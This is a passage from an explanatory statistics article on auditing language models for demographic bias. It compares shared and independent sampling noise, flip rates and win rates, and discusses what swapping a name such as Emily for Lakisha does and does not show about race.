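None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of the two studies remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest difference in average pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant after a less strict correction within one model and setting. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or were offered opioids more often than White men. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and the study of the six cases alone could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

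Using the same seed across identities removed a lot of noise in some models. On the Q-Pain cases with race and sex stated, Ministral 3 14B's pain rating differed between identities in 50% of comparisons with different seeds, but in only 10% with the same seed. The model also changed its rating half the time when it received the identical prompt with a new seed, so the 50% doesn't by itself indicate extreme bias.

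In other models, sharing the seed made no difference. Young and Matthews divided the flip rate with matching seeds by the flip rate with different seeds, so a ratio near 1 means that sharing the seed did not reduce flips. The table gives the median ratio for models they ran both with little or no reasoning and with more.

| Model | Average tokens, little or no reasoning | Ratio | Average tokens, more reasoning | Ratio |
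| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67 | 0.18 | 612 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 0.50 | 620 | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.6 | 60 | 0.66 | 1,325 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 70 | 0.68 | 1,339 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72 | 0.71 | 1,326 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97 | 0.73 | 849 | 1.03 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 113 | 0.99 | 990 | 1.06 |

The ratios in the last column are no better than those of unpaired replies, because two models that ran without a seed, and so could not have benefited from sharing one, had ratios of 0.93 and 0.94. This would be expected if several hundred tokens of reasoning made the two replies diverge before the answer. Length isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 mini averaged 56 tokens and still had a ratio of 1.03. Its provider accepted the seed, but the seed may not have reproduced the same draws. Young and Matthews did not check this by sending an identical prompt and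 seed twice.

They also used whatever sampler came with the software serving each model. This does not affect the average differences, but the individual pairs are counterfactuals only under each provider's sampler, and their flip rates may not be comparable with those from Gumbel-max.

Even when the seed works, individual changes don't imply a gap between groups. On the six cases with race and sex stated, Gemma 3 12B changed its pain rating in 10.5% of same-seed pairs, compared with 8.3% for two runs of an identical prompt. The changes went in both directions, and none of the average differences was significant. Young and Matthews think the model reacts to the patient's identity without consistently favouring anyone. Llama's census lists may be another example, since the women's incomes rose in some cases and fell in others.

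The pain audit also shows how one name can create an apparent bias. When only names signalled identity, Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than those for the other White man, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name, the audit would have reported that the model rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's.

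## How does it compare with sampling each prompt independently?

The main results of the pain audit were differences in average ratings. Young and Matthews could have estimated the same differences with a separate seed for every reply, but sharing the seed made some estimates more precise. The choice matters more for other measures, such as the flip rate, because shared noise and independent resampling measure different things and can give very different numbers for the same model.

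### The average difference is the same

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. An auditor submits each application twice, once under the name Emily and once under the name Lakisha, to find out how much more often the model rejects Lakisha. Let *X* be 1 if the model rejects Emily and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the same for Lakisha. The auditor's estimate is the average of *Y* − *X* over all the pairs. In the long run, that average is

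*E[Y − X] = E[Y] − E[X]*

This holds however the two replies are related. Under either design, each reply on its own is an ordinary sample from the model, so *E[X]* and *E[Y]* are the two rejection rates, and both designs estimate the same gap. Corvelo Benz and colleagues make this argument about the average scores of two models on the same test.

### How sharing noise affects precision

The designs differ in how much the estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the audit. The variance of a difference is

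*Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)*

The covariance is positive if the two decisions tend to go the same way. For a given application, independent noise makes it zero. Sharing the noise can change the covariance but leaves *Var(X)* and *Var(Y)* as they were, so

*Variance with independent noise = variance with shared noise + 2 Cov(X, Y)*

where the covariance is the one under shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues state this identity for pairs of models. If the covariance is positive, sharing the noise makes the estimate more precise. At zero it makes no difference, and if the covariance is negative, sharing the noise makes the estimate worse.

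When an audit covers many applications, the covariance in the identity should be calculated within each application and then averaged over applications. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use the ordinary covariance, letting the prompt vary as well as the noise. This makes it too large, because it also reflects that some prompts are easier than others. Suppose a model always rejects weak applications and always accepts strong ones. Its decisions for Emily and Lakisha are perfectly correlated across applications, but there is no sampling noise to remove, so the two designs are equally precise. The error matters little, because the paper's proofs for particular kinds of answer and its measurements both work within each prompt.

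Those proofs cover two cases where the covariance is positive. In the first, the answer is one of two tokens and the sampler is stable. In the second, the answer is a single token from a larger set, the sampler is Gumbel-max, and the two distributions are close enough, though the proof doesn't quantify how close.

Researchers who run simulations have long used this technique under the name common random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes its use in epidemic models. A weakness of sharing a seed in these models is that one extra infection changes which random numbers later events receive, much as an extra word does in a long reply.

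### Rejection rates of 30% and 34%

Suppose the model rejects Emily 30% of the time and Lakisha 34% of the time, and gives its decision as a single token. The table shows the results an auditor would expect from 1,000 pairs if the sampler is stable.

| | Independent noise | Shared noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model rejects both | 102 | 300 |
| Model rejects only Emily | 198 | 0 |
| Model rejects only Lakisha | 238 | 40 |
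| Model rejects neither | 462 | 660 |
| Flip rate | 43.6% | 4% |
| Gap in rejection rates | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.021 | 0.006 |

With independent noise, the model rejects both in 0.30 × 0.34 = 10.2% of pairs, and the other counts are calculated the same way. With shared noise, stability means that the model rejects Lakisha whenever it rejects Emily, so in the 4% of pairs where the decisions differ, it rejects only Lakisha.

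The variance of a single difference is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.4344 with independent noise and 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 with shared noise. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives the standard errors in the table. The two variances differ by 0.396, which is twice the covariance of 0.198, as expected from the identity.

An auditor using independent noise would typically report a gap of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 8.1, which includes zero. With shared noise, the interval would run from about 2.8 to 5.2. To get the same precision with independent noise, the auditor would need about 11,300 pairs.

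The advantage is greatest when the gap is small, which is also when an auditor most needs the precision.

| Rejection rates | Variance, independent noise | Variance, shared noise | Independent pairs needed to match one shared pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 31% | 0.424 | 0.010 | 43 |
| 30% and 34% | 0.434 | 0.038 | 11 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.460 | 0.160 | 3 |

These figures are the best case, because the decision has only two options and comes before the replies can diverge. After several hundred tokens of reasoning, the correlation may be close to zero, which would eliminate the advantage.

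Sharing noise can even increase the standard error if the same token means different things in the two prompts. Suppose the model answers with a letter, and the auditor has shuffled the options so that "A" means reject for Emily but accept for Lakisha. The model picks "A" with probability 0.30 for Emily and 0.66 for Lakisha. Under a stable sampler, any noise that gives "A" for Emily also gives "A" for Lakisha, so the model accepts Lakisha every time it rejects Emily. The gap is still 4 points, but the decisions now disagree in 64% of pairs and the standard error rises to 0.025, which is higher than with independent noise.

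### What a flip rate means without shared noise

When each run uses fresh noise, two runs of Emily's own application disagree in 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42% of cases. If swapping Emily for Lakisha changed 43.6% of decisions, that would be only 1.6 percentage points above this same-prompt baseline. An auditor who uses independent noise has to know the baseline to interpret the flip rate.

Bellibatlu and colleagues, who call the baseline the instability floor, derive the exact relation for a yes-or-no decision:

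*Flip rate = average of the two same-prompt baselines + (gap in rates)²*

Lakisha's baseline is 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or 44.9%. The average of the two baselines is 43.44%, and squaring the gap of 0.04 adds 0.16 points, which gives 43.6%. Because the gap is squared, a gap of 10 points would add only one point to the flip rate. A flip rate that matches the baseline is therefore very weak evidence that the model treats the groups alike.

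The comparison also depends on whose application the auditor reruns. The swap seems to add 1.6 points of disagreement to Emily's baseline of 42%, but to make the model more consistent when compared with Lakisha's baseline of 44.9%. An audit that compares the flip rate with a baseline should measure the baseline for both names.

To estimate how often two independent runs of the same prompt disagree, the auditor has to run it repeatedly. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and if the model rejects the applicant in *k* of the ten runs, *k*(10 − *k*) of those pairs disagree. With three rejections, that is 21 of 45, or 47%. The estimate from a single application is rough, so the auditor averages over many applications.

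Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the changes, which needs only one run per prompt. McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ and checks whether they split evenly between the two directions. In the example, independent noise gives 238 pairs against Lakisha and 198 against Emily. If the two rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Shared noise gives 40 pairs against Lakisha and none against Emily, which chance would almost never produce. The test can miss bias that favours one group in some cases and the other group in others, because the changes cancel out.

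### Sampling noise and sensitivity to wording

With shared noise, rerunning the same prompt gives the same answer, so any change in the answer comes from the edit to the prompt. The change may still reflect a general sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, changing the gender in medical questions altered 14.9% of answers, while paraphrasing the questions altered 14.1%.

The same researchers also revisited MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that models react to a patient's gender and to the style of the text. When the researchers compared those reactions with the effect of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, while chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

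The researchers still found a clear gender bias when they applied the comparison with paraphrases to a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies.

### When there is no need to sample

In the example with shared noise, the 4% flip rate equals the gap in rejection rates, so an auditor who already knows the two rejection rates learns nothing more from the flip rate.

Across a varied set of applications, the flip rate can reveal gaps that cancel out in the average. Suppose that in half of the applications the model rejects Emily 30% of the time and Lakisha 34%, and in the other half the rates are reversed. The average gap is zero, but the flip rate with shared noise is still 4%, because it averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction. With independent noise, the flip rate would be only 0.16 points above the average baseline, which is too little to notice.

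Even then, the auditor may not need to generate any replies. If the decision is a single token, the model computes its probability before sampling, and the auditor can read 0.30 and 0.34 directly. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about their two-option case. These probabilities have no sampling error, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether the chosen applications are typical.

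*Compared to What?* found that measures based on the probabilities of the answer options detect effects much more reliably than flip rates, because they also capture shifts that don't change the most likely answer.

An auditor can read the probability of rejection directly only if the provider reveals token probabilities and the model gives its decision first. If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning before it decides, the probability of rejection depends on that paragraph. The auditor then has to sample many paragraphs and average over them, and must again choose between shared and independent noise.

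### Measures that depend on the pairing

The average gap is the same under both designs because an auditor can compute it from two separate piles of replies. Shuffling Lakisha's pile wouldn't change her rejection rate. A flip rate measures how often the reply to Emily differs from the reply to Lakisha it is paired with, so shuffling either pile can change it.

Suppose the model writes feedback on each application, and the auditor measures the distance between two replies by counting the words that differ. With independent noise, most of that distance would appear even between two replies to the same prompt, because the model can phrase the same feedback in many ways. Shared noise gives identical prompts a distance of zero, so any distance comes from the edit to the prompt and the later differences it causes.

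The pairing also affects side-by-side judgements, in which a person or another model sees two replies and says which is better or calls a tie. If an acceptance always beats a rejection, then with independent noise Emily wins 23.8% of pairs and Lakisha wins 19.8%, while with shared noise Emily wins 4% and Lakisha wins none. Emily's lead is 4 points either way, but her win rate is about six times as high with independent noise.

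### Ranking three groups

The difference in win rates can change which group comes out ahead only when there are three or more groups. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show how this can happen with an example about three models and two prompts. The table applies their numbers to three demographic groups and two equally common types of application. Each group's win rate is its average against the other two.

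| Group | Accepted, type 1 | Accepted, type 2 | Average acceptance | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Group C ranks first and group A last with independent noise, but group A ranks first and group B last with shared noise. More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since the rankings are based on exact long-run values.

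A win rate ignores losses. On type 2 applications, the model always accepts group A, so group A never loses, but it seldom wins because the model accepts the other groups about 90% of the time. On type 1 applications, the acceptance rate is close to 50%, and independent noise produces many wins in both directions by chance. Groups B and C get more of these wins than group A does, and their losses, which are also due to chance, don't count against them.

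Subtracting losses from wins gives the order A, C, B under both designs, the same order as the average acceptance rates. An auditor who wants to know which group fares best can therefore avoid the problem by comparing average outcomes. If the replies are free text and side-by-side judgements are the only practical measure, counting losses as well as wins still helps, though judgements of whole texts may not follow the pattern in this example as neatly.

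### Savings in tests of real models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested these predictions on models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their first experiments used MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with each model answering in a single letter. For the main result, they compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the college computer science questions, running each question with ten seeds. They treated the difference between the two models over all 1,000 samples as the truth, then measured the error of estimates from smaller samples. To reach an average error of about 0.034, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with independent noise.

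The saving depended heavily on how similar the models were. It reached 75% for the most similar pairs, but when two models were very different, their scores had almost no correlation and the two designs performed equally well. Many of the similar pairs were a model and its quantized version, a copy that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Among eight Qwen models, shared noise saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs on these MMLU questions, 61% on school mathematics and 32% on programming.

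In a second set of experiments, the models answered 500 questions from real chatbot users, again with ten seeds, and GPT-4o judged the replies side by side. Sharing the noise produced more ties. An 8-bit quantized version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama tied with the original model 24% more often, and with two other quantized versions 11% and 15% more often.

| Model | Win rate, independent noise | Rank | Win rate, shared noise | Rank |
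| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 1 | 0.367 | 1 |
| Its 8-bit version | 0.383 | 1 | 0.356 | 2 |
| Its 4-bit version (bitsandbytes) | 0.346 | 3 | 0.334 | 3 |
| Its 4-bit version (AWQ) | 0.331 | 4 | 0.316 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.283 | 5 | 0.279 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.166 | 6 | 0.165 | 6 |

The ranking changes much less than in the example with three groups. The original model and its 8-bit version were tied under independent noise, but the original ranked higher under shared noise. The Qwen and Mistral rankings changed in the same way. No pair of models with a clear order under independent noise reversed order under shared noise.

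The comparisons above are between different models on the same prompt. The same algebra applies to one model on two prompts, but the savings may differ. If changing a single name alters the model's probabilities less than quantization does, an audit could save even more. But it could save much less on longer replies, which have room to diverge after the first letter, as the pain audit suggests for models that reason at length.

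Counterfactual generation can also reduce the amount of scoring. If the two replies in a pair are identical, they add nothing to the average difference, so nobody has to grade them. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives a rule for deciding in advance which replies need a score, and notes that independent sampling usually saves little scoring because few replies match. This could help an audit in which clinicians rate the replies and their time costs far more than the computing.

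### Paired seeds in an economic simulation

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) studied the same design in a simulated economy where 100 households and a government learn how to behave. Sharma compared a government that could pay everyone a basic income with one that could not. For each of 22 seeds, both versions started from the same random conditions and faced the same random events.

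The two versions' results for output per person and wealth inequality had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 across three government objectives. The table shows the estimated effect of the basic income when the government aimed for both high output and low inequality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 1.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
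| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

In the paired analysis, basic income reduced inequality of wealth, while the other analysis is inconclusive. Both columns use the same estimates and differ only in how the uncertainty is calculated. An auditor who generates replies with shared noise but then compares the groups with a test for independent samples makes the same mistake and loses the precision gained from sharing the noise.

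Sharma also gives a simple rule for how much pairing helps. If the two outcomes have about the same variance and a correlation of *ρ*, then *r* paired runs estimate the difference between them about as precisely as *r*/(1 − *ρ*) independent ones. The decisions for Emily and Lakisha have a correlation of 0.91, which gives a factor of about 11, in line with the earlier calculation. The factor is 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and less than 1 when the correlation is negative, a case Sharma warns about.

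The high correlations come from one simulator and may not carry over to text. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few broad tax policies the government learned, and that adding a basic income then changed only the details. A language model's reply has no obvious equivalent to this small set of policies.

### How recent audits handle chance

Many bias audits neither use the same random noise for the prompts they compare nor measure how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. Young and Matthews describe their audit as the first in pain assessment to use the same seed within every comparison and to report a same-prompt baseline. Two other audits, from 2025 and 2026, lack such a baseline, which matters much more in one than in the other.

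*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a tool that generates pairs of prompts from a list of known stereotypes. In one pair, one prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the other asks the same about straight men. CAFFE collects one reply to each prompt, scores how similar the two replies are, and records a "fairness bug" if the similarity falls below 0.9. On 10,858 pairs, it recorded bugs in 75% for GPT-4o mini, 88.5% for Mistral 7B and 92.6% for Llama 2 7B.

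These numbers are very hard to interpret. The paper gives no temperature or seed for the experiments and reports no reruns of the same prompt. Two replies to an identical question can differ in wording and emphasis, and if 70% of such pairs also fell below 0.9, a rate of 75% would be very weak evidence of bias. Even without this random variation, a good answer about gay men's experiences should differ from one about straight men's. Parziale and colleagues accept that some differences are legitimate and leave the final judgement to the person running the test.

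The choice of similarity score adds to the problem. Parziale and colleagues tried three scores and kept the one that flagged the most pairs. That score uses latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by their patterns of word use. A score based on BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of text as numbers, flagged at most 6.3% of the GPT-4o mini pairs at the same threshold. Without a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt, we cannot tell whether the chosen score is better at finding bias or just more sensitive to ordinary variation.

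Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice, using 30 prompts and eight descriptions of the user. The descriptions differed in age, gender and whether the user was born in the United States or had immigrated. Each model gave one reply per combination, at a temperature of 0.2 and without a fixed seed. The researchers counted features such as hedging words ("might", "perhaps") and compared the replies to each prompt across the eight descriptions.

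This design also has no same-prompt baseline, but it needs one much less than CAFFE does. The researchers compared signed differences, such as more or less hedging, and random differences tend to cancel out over 30 prompts. Their statistical test accounts for the remaining noise, because that noise is part of the variation between prompts. Comparing replies to the same prompt removes differences between topics but not sampling noise, so the estimates are less precise than they might have been with shared noise.

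The more serious problem is the number of comparisons. Eight descriptions form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on two models and two main measures, sentiment and hedging, takes 112 tests. We would expect five or six results below the 5% threshold by chance alone. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report three such results among the largest gaps they list. They do not correct for the number of tests, and they call the findings exploratory.

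The largest hedging gaps are also small in absolute terms. GPT-4 averaged 0.73 hedging words for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. The paper describes these as rates per 100 words, but all its published averages for hedging and politeness are multiples of one thirtieth, so they look more like counts per reply. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words across 30 replies for the men and 12 across 30 for the women. Running each prompt several more times would show whether this difference persists.

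*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* always takes the most likely token. This means that in principle it needs no same-prompt baseline, but also that it tests only the model's top choice.

### Which design suits which question

| What the auditor wants to know | Suitable design |
| --- | --- |
| Does a one-token decision favour one group on average? | Read the probabilities directly, if the provider reveals them |
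| Does a short reply favour one group on average? | Shared noise, with a new seed for each case and a test on the paired differences |
| Does a decision after long reasoning favour one group on average? | Either design, with many runs; sharing noise may add little precision |
| Does a hosted model that ignores seeds favour one group on average? | Independent resampling, with many runs and a test of direction |
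| Does the swap push different cases in opposite directions? | Probabilities or many runs for each case; shared noise also works for short decisions |
| Does the swap change the text more than a harmless edit does? | Shared noise for both edits |
| How often would two similar applicants get different decisions in practice? | Independent resampling, with a same-prompt baseline for both versions |
| Which of several groups gets the best replies? | Average scores, or wins minus losses, under either design |
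| What would this particular person have been told? | A rerun with the original noise, given an assumption about the sampler |

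## What does a changed reply entitle an auditor to claim?

Suppose a company's language model accepts a job application from Emily. An auditor changes the name to Lakisha, reruns the model with the same sampling noise, and gets a rejection. The auditor could make several claims, from a narrow statement about two pieces of text to an accusation that the model wronged someone.

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
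| --- | --- |
| Changing these words changes how often the model rejects | Two prompts that differ only in those words, and control over chance |
| This particular reply would have been different | The same, plus a specified sampler |
| The applicant's race caused the change | Evidence that the words convey race and nothing else that affects the reply |
| The model is unfair to this applicant | A standard of fair treatment and, under some standards, a causal model of the applicant's life |

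The assumptions get harder to check further down the table, but a claim doesn't always need all the assumptions listed above it. For example, an auditor can argue that race caused a gap in average rejection rates without assuming anything about the sampler.

### The effect of the words

The claim about words is the safest because the auditor writes both prompts and changes only the name. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the exact sampling mechanism doesn't matter for questions about interventions, such as this one, as long as it picks tokens with the right probabilities. With enough runs, an auditor can say that writing Lakisha instead of Emily raises the rejection rate from 30% to 34% on these applications, with this model and these settings.

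If each run used fresh noise, one changed reply is almost no evidence that the name altered the model's probabilities. With shared noise, the reply would have stayed the same if every probability had stayed the same. So if the setup reproduces the original reply when nothing changes, a single different word shows that the name altered the probabilities somewhere. When the decision is the first token, has only two options and comes from a stable sampler, the change also shows the direction, because an acceptance can turn into a rejection only if rejection became more likely. It doesn't show how much more likely rejection became, and a harmless edit might have had the same effect.

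### How many replies would have changed

To say that this very applicant would have got a different answer, the auditor needs to know how the replies to the two prompts pair up. The rejection rates limit the possibilities. For any given noise, the model either rejects the application under both names, under neither, only as Emily or only as Lakisha. Beckers uses the same four types of response to show how little the rates settle. Write *b* for the share of noise that leads to rejection under both names. Then

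*Flip rate = (0.30 − b) + (0.34 − b) = 0.64 − 2b*

The model can't reject both more often than it rejects Emily, so *b* is at most 0.30 and could be as low as 0. The flip rate can therefore be anywhere from 4% to 64%.

| | Fewest flips | Independent draws | Most flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects under both names | 30% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Rejects only as Emily | 0% | 19.8% | 30% |
| Rejects only as Lakisha | 4% | 23.8% | 34% |
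| Rejects under neither name | 66% | 46.2% | 36% |
| Flip rate | 4% | 43.6% | 64% |
| Share of Lakisha's rejections that would have been acceptances for Emily | 12% | 70% | 100% |

Every column has the same two rejection rates, so an auditor cannot identify the counterfactual from ordinary replies. Counterfactual stability selects the first column because it rules out rejecting only Emily when rejection is more likely for Lakisha. A sampler would have to assign rejection to the low random numbers when its probability is 30% and to the high ones when it is 34% to produce the last column. That would be an odd design, but the sampler's replies to each prompt would look normal.

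For rejection rates *p* and *q*, the flip rate is at least the difference between them and at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. This range is narrow when the model is nearly certain. If the model rejects Emily 2% of the time and Lakisha 6% of the time, the flip rate must be between 4% and 8%, and at least two thirds of Lakisha's rejections would have been acceptances for Emily. An auditor can make this strong claim about individual cases without assuming anything about the sampler.

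An auditor can often narrow the range by measuring the rejection rates for each application separately. Suppose the model always rejects 28% of the applications and never rejects 64%. It rejects each of the remaining 8% a quarter of the time for Emily and three quarters of the time for Lakisha. The overall rates are still 30% and 34%, but the flip rate must now be between 4% and 8%, because the sampler affects only the applications where the model is undecided.

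### Beckers's case for a fresh run

Beckers argues that the search for the right pairing is unnecessary, because a fresh run on the changed prompt already gives a counterfactual. Beckers calls this the simple semantics, and writes it as

*P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*)*

The left side is the probability of reply *y\** to the changed prompt *x\**, given that the model actually replied *y* to *x*. The right side is the ordinary probability of *y\** when someone submits *x\**. The original reply *y* doesn't appear on the right side, so it doesn't affect the probability of *y\**.

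Everyone accepts this at temperature 0, where the reply is a fixed function of the prompt. People disagree about higher temperatures because they interpret "language model" in two ways. On the literal reading, the model is the program that runs, including the pseudo-random number generator and whatever sets its seed. On the idealised reading, each token is a truly random draw from the next-token distribution, and the generator and its seeding are not part of the model.

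Beckers thinks the literal reading makes counterfactuals depend on trivia. For example, a system might take its seed from the clock. If someone prompts it on Tuesday and asks what it would have replied to another prompt, adding "and if it had been Wednesday" could change the answer completely, although the day has nothing to do with either prompt. The idealised reading avoids this and fits how people normally think of a model, as something that gives each reply a probability.

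The simple semantics follows from the idealised reading. When we see a random mechanism produce an output from some input, we learn only how it behaved on that input. In a language model, the input to every step is the whole text so far, including the prompt. Changing one word of the prompt therefore gives every step an input it never received, and the original reply gives us no information about how any step would behave on its new input.

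On this view, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues mix the two readings. They include the sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but they also replace one sampler with another and treat the result as the same model, which makes sense only on the idealised reading. Beckers's explanation is that they ask what the model might have replied *if that reply had been close to the original*, which is a narrower question than what it might have replied. The preference for closeness comes from the method, not from the model.

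In an example from the paper, a model picks one of 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and a change to the prompt leaves all the probabilities the same. Under stability the outcome always stays the same, while under the simple semantics it stays the same only one time in a thousand. Both answers are coherent, but an auditor who wants to know whether the change mattered will find the second one odd, because a detail with no influence on the model appears to alter the outcome almost every time. The simple semantics describes what might have happened, so a different reply under it isn't a sign that the change influenced the model.

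### Stability without a special sampler

Beckers accepts that closeness is sometimes useful, and recovers it without noise variables. A *selection function* lists the outcomes that count as possible in the counterfactual, given what actually happened. The method takes the ordinary distribution for the changed prompt, removes the outcomes not on the list, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. To get stability, the list contains the original outcome and every outcome whose probability rose relative to the original's.

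This works on any model, including a hosted one with an unknown sampler, and it avoids some arbitrary features of Gumbel-max. In one of Beckers's tables, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 before a change and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 after it. The second outcome occurred, but the change makes it impossible. Beckers's method splits the cases 40% to 60% between the other two, matching their new probabilities. Gumbel-max splits them 35% to 65%, a shift that neither the observation nor the stability rule requires.

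But the stable version has a cost that matters a great deal in an audit. Suppose the model accepted Emily. Rejection has become more likely for Lakisha, so both outcomes are on the list, and the method gives Lakisha her ordinary 34% chance of rejection. If the model rejected Emily, only rejection is on the list. Averaging over what happened to Emily gives

*0.70 × 0.34 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.538*

Lakisha's rejection rate is 53.8% in the counterfactual replies but 34% in the model's actual replies. An auditor who used these counterfactuals to measure bias would estimate a gap of nearly 24 points when the actual gap is 4. A shared-noise sampler can't cause this error, because each reply in the pair is an ordinary sample for its own prompt. The simple semantics also preserves the averages. Beckers suggests designing different selection functions for different auditing tasks, and a function for measuring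 gaps would need to preserve the averages too.

### Who chooses the sampler

The best answer to the objection that the choice of sampler is arbitrary is that someone always has to choose one. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the choice is entirely up to whoever runs the evaluation, and that PyTorch's default sampler already implements Gumbel-max. An auditor of an open model may therefore not have to replace the model's existing sampler.

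In that case the counterfactual is a fact about a working system. The objection about Tuesday and Wednesday is also much weaker, since the auditor has saved the generator's states and asks only what the same random numbers would have given with a different name. The clock helped determine those numbers, but the auditor holds them fixed. Beckers's remaining criticism is that the result belongs to the model and its sampler together. The auditor can therefore claim that "this system, with the random numbers it used that day, would have accepted her as Emily", but the claim that "the model would have accepted her as Emily" is too broad.

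If the original reply came from a hosted service with an undisclosed sampler, however, reproducing the case with Gumbel-max tells the auditor about their own setup, not the service's. For the original applicant, the auditor can claim only the range of 12% to 100% from the table, or a narrower one if the model's output for that application was close to certain.

### What a name conveys

None of this establishes that *race* made the difference. The auditor changed a name, and a name tells a reader many things.

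The best evidence on this comes from surveys of people. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 Americans what they assumed about people with particular names, using 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents expected people with White and Asian names to have the most education and the highest incomes, followed by those with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. Even when a short description said that someone had a high school diploma or a college degree, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with White names. The gap was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities.

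Names convey age as well. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) tested 228 first names on 830 people. On average, they imagined Deloris as 67 and Cayden as 16. Names that sounded older were more likely to sound White, and no name in the sample suggested someone both old and Black, even though Johfre had included names common among Black men a century ago. The Black-sounding names in a famous résumé experiment also seemed younger than the White-sounding ones, so a preference for older applicants could explain part of the gap that researchers attributed to race. Names can also suggest a country of origin, which matters if a model associates foreign names with weaker English or uncertain work permits.

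Choosing names more carefully helps only partly, because the names that signal race most clearly tend to signal class too. Gaddis (2017) found that people were more likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn or Tanisha, than among those of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen or Nia. *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics and found wide variation even among names of the same race and gender, which is a good reason to use many names instead of one or two.

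Some researchers defend using names to signal race. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola used an audit with many aliases and detailed public records to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else. Crabtree and colleagues cite this work as evidence that class signals do not influence the people being studied, but they object that public records show the actual characteristics of people with a given name, while an experiment depends on what its subjects believe about them.

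### What a model takes from a name

Language models learn from text, so they may not share survey respondents' beliefs. Two studies from 2026 questioned models directly and got very different results.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the first and last name on otherwise identical profiles. When asked what the names suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their impressions of social status varied with it. In hiring, profiles with names associated with White men received the lowest scores wherever a difference survived correction for multiple tests, though the differences were small. Morla and colleagues describe any such gap as a response to everything the name conveys, and say they change a proxy for how someone might perceive the applicant, not the applicant's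 race.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used first names alone and let the models answer "Unknown". For prompts with a typically Black name, GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user in 9 to 36% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 5 to 11%, depending on the list of names. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, both models inferred a Black user about 99% of the time. The surnames and the "Unknown" option may explain much of the contrast with *AgentFairBench*. Either way, an auditor who finds no gap between the replies for two first names can't conclude that the model ignores race, since it may not have inferred race from the names.

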